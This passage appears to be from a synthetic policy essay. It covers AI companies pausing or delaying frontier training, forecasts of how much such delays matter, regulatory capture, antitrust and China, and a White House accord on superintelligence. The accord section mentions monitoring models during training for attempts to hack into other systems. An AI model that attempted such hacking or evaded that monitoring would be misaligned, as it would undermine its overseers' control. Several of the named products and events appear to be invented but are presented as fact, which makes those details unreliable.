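Altman quickly agreed with Amodei's September essay and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI as well. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also supported the proposal. But thezvi finds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that evaluators have not received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

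There is less evidence that one company's pause led another to slow down. None of the reasons listed in the table of pauses is a rival's restraint. The closest case is Anthropic, which disclosed in its 26 October prospectus that it had "recently" chosen to delay pre-training a new model by more than a month, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. OpenAI had paused its most capable models a month earlier. Anthropic said it delayed to protect against theft, though the order of events would also fit a response to OpenAI's pause.

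Companies kept releasing models in the meantime. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 three weeks before his second. Meta released Muse Wonder in October. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a Freedom Bunker post hostile to Amodei's proposals, reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Most of these models must have been in training before the September pause, so their release isn't evidence that any company sped up to exploit it. Rivals have also had too little time to respond to Anthropic's November announcement, so their next training runs will be more informative.

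On thezvi's reading, Anthropic's prospectus makes slowing down conditional on the whole industry doing so, yet the same document disclosed a delay that Anthropic had chosen alone. The two are compatible if Anthropic will accept a short delay by itself but will accept a long one only if its rivals slow down too. We would expect this of a business that can tolerate falling behind for a few months but not for years.

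### Are the pauses too small to matter?

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial", because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Past leads on Epoch AI's index support him. The median one lasted about seven weeks, so a model that arrives six weeks late may never take the lead.

But a delay that is expensive for Anthropic may do little for safety. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate how far each measure would push back dangerous AI. The six-week delay would push it back by a median of only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so the January run can use better methods than one that began in November.

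Waiting periods did better because they would apply to each new model. If Anthropic kept its 14-day rule throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, Lifland estimates that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. With Amodei's 60 to 90 days, the delays would be about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for office work. These are medians of very wide ranges, and for the longer wait Lifland generously assumed that it would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement.

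A company could hardly adopt the longer wait alone. If leads last seven weeks, a rival would usually have a better model by the time the company could use its new one for research. The 14-day rule takes up less than a third of a typical lead, which may be why Anthropic was willing to try it without waiting for a law.

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot verify the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. Anthropic also decides when its security is good enough and which research counts as safety work, which is exempt from the 14-day rule. These criticisms are fair, but even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic postponed something, because the prospectus disclosed the delay. Evaluators with real access to Anthropic could check the rest.

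Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the delay was announced. But the index company MSCI added the stock to its global indexes that same day, which forced many funds to buy it, so the rise is weak evidence of what the delay will cost.

### Who gains from limits

Critics suspect Anthropic of seeking what economists call regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect it from competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, made this accusation in 2025. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argues that when rules are made for companies with "armies of lawyers", incumbents can write them and shut out newcomers. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic's earlier call for developers to slow down or pause came in June, days after the company had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares.

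The timing is suspicious, but it is only weak evidence of a financial motive. A call for restraint can reassure investors worried about a disaster but alarm those paying for growth. Amodei's second essay came out 11 days after the shares began trading, so it can't have been meant to raise their opening price.

The content of his proposals is better evidence. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they follow the rules. A company that only wanted protection would normally ask for a single national standard and immunity in return for obeying it. However, a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked in October, and a senior Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise it, including on whether federal rules would override state laws.

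UA.News reports a more general reply from the economist Alex Tabarrok. He argues that real regulatory capture takes years and happens mostly out of public view, whereas the argument over AI is public and most voters are wary of the industry. That makes capture less likely at the start, but an agency that depends on the developers for its expertise could still come to favour them later.

### Agreements between competitors

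Competition law generally bars rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google privately agreed to delay their next models, customers could argue that a cartel had deprived them of better products. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Legislation would avoid the legal risk, because each company would be obeying a law rather than keeping a promise to its competitors. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that companies should set voluntary standards in the meantime. Companies could probably defend an agreement on how to test models more easily than one on when to train them. A developer can also slow down or publish its test scores on its own, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. The legal risk is therefore greatest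 for binding common limits like those OpenAI proposes, which are also the limits most likely to end a race.

### China and Washington

A slowdown limited to American companies might let Chinese ones catch up. Amodei puts the American lead at six to 12 months, less than the extra year or two he would like for safety research. American companies could take that much time and stay ahead only if China slowed down as well, whether by agreement or because it lacked the means to continue.

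Amodei relies partly on rivals lacking the means to keep up. He wants tighter controls on chips and the machines that make them, better protection against theft, and measures to stop rivals training their models on the outputs of American ones. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger in practice than Amodei suggests, because a company that can catch up by imitation may not be able to push ahead by itself.

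Lifland draws the opposite conclusion from the short lead. He thinks it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe, so restraint by one country can't be enough. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have it resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing. They disagree mainly about how much time safety requires, and neither can demonstrate that his answer is right.

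Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". thezvi wants him to say whether he would support one that included every country, because his answer would help distinguish his fear of China from his belief that AI's benefits justify continuing, as reasons for opposing a pause.

Neither government welcomed the September plan. According to Alberto, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American hegemony in technology. Talks between the two countries have since produced ways to share warnings but no limit on development.

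### What the White House accord binds

On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the company signatories as Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. No one from Microsoft or Amazon is on the list.

The companies promised to monitor their models during training as well as after release, for dangerous abilities and for attempts to hack into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor will check it independently, and a board committee will receive the results and make sure any problems get fixed. Monitoring during training is a useful addition because a model can do damage inside a company months before customers see it.

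No law enforces these promises. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the companies have no common auditor or testing method, so each can choose its own. The four layers don't limit how capable a model may become or how quickly a company may build the next one, so a developer could keep every promise in the accord and still race.

The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and Altman has suggested that they discuss perplexity at those meetings. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the accord also says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that a new government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days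 of its creation on 4 October. The deadline falls around the start of February 2027, shortly after Anthropic expects to begin its postponed training run.
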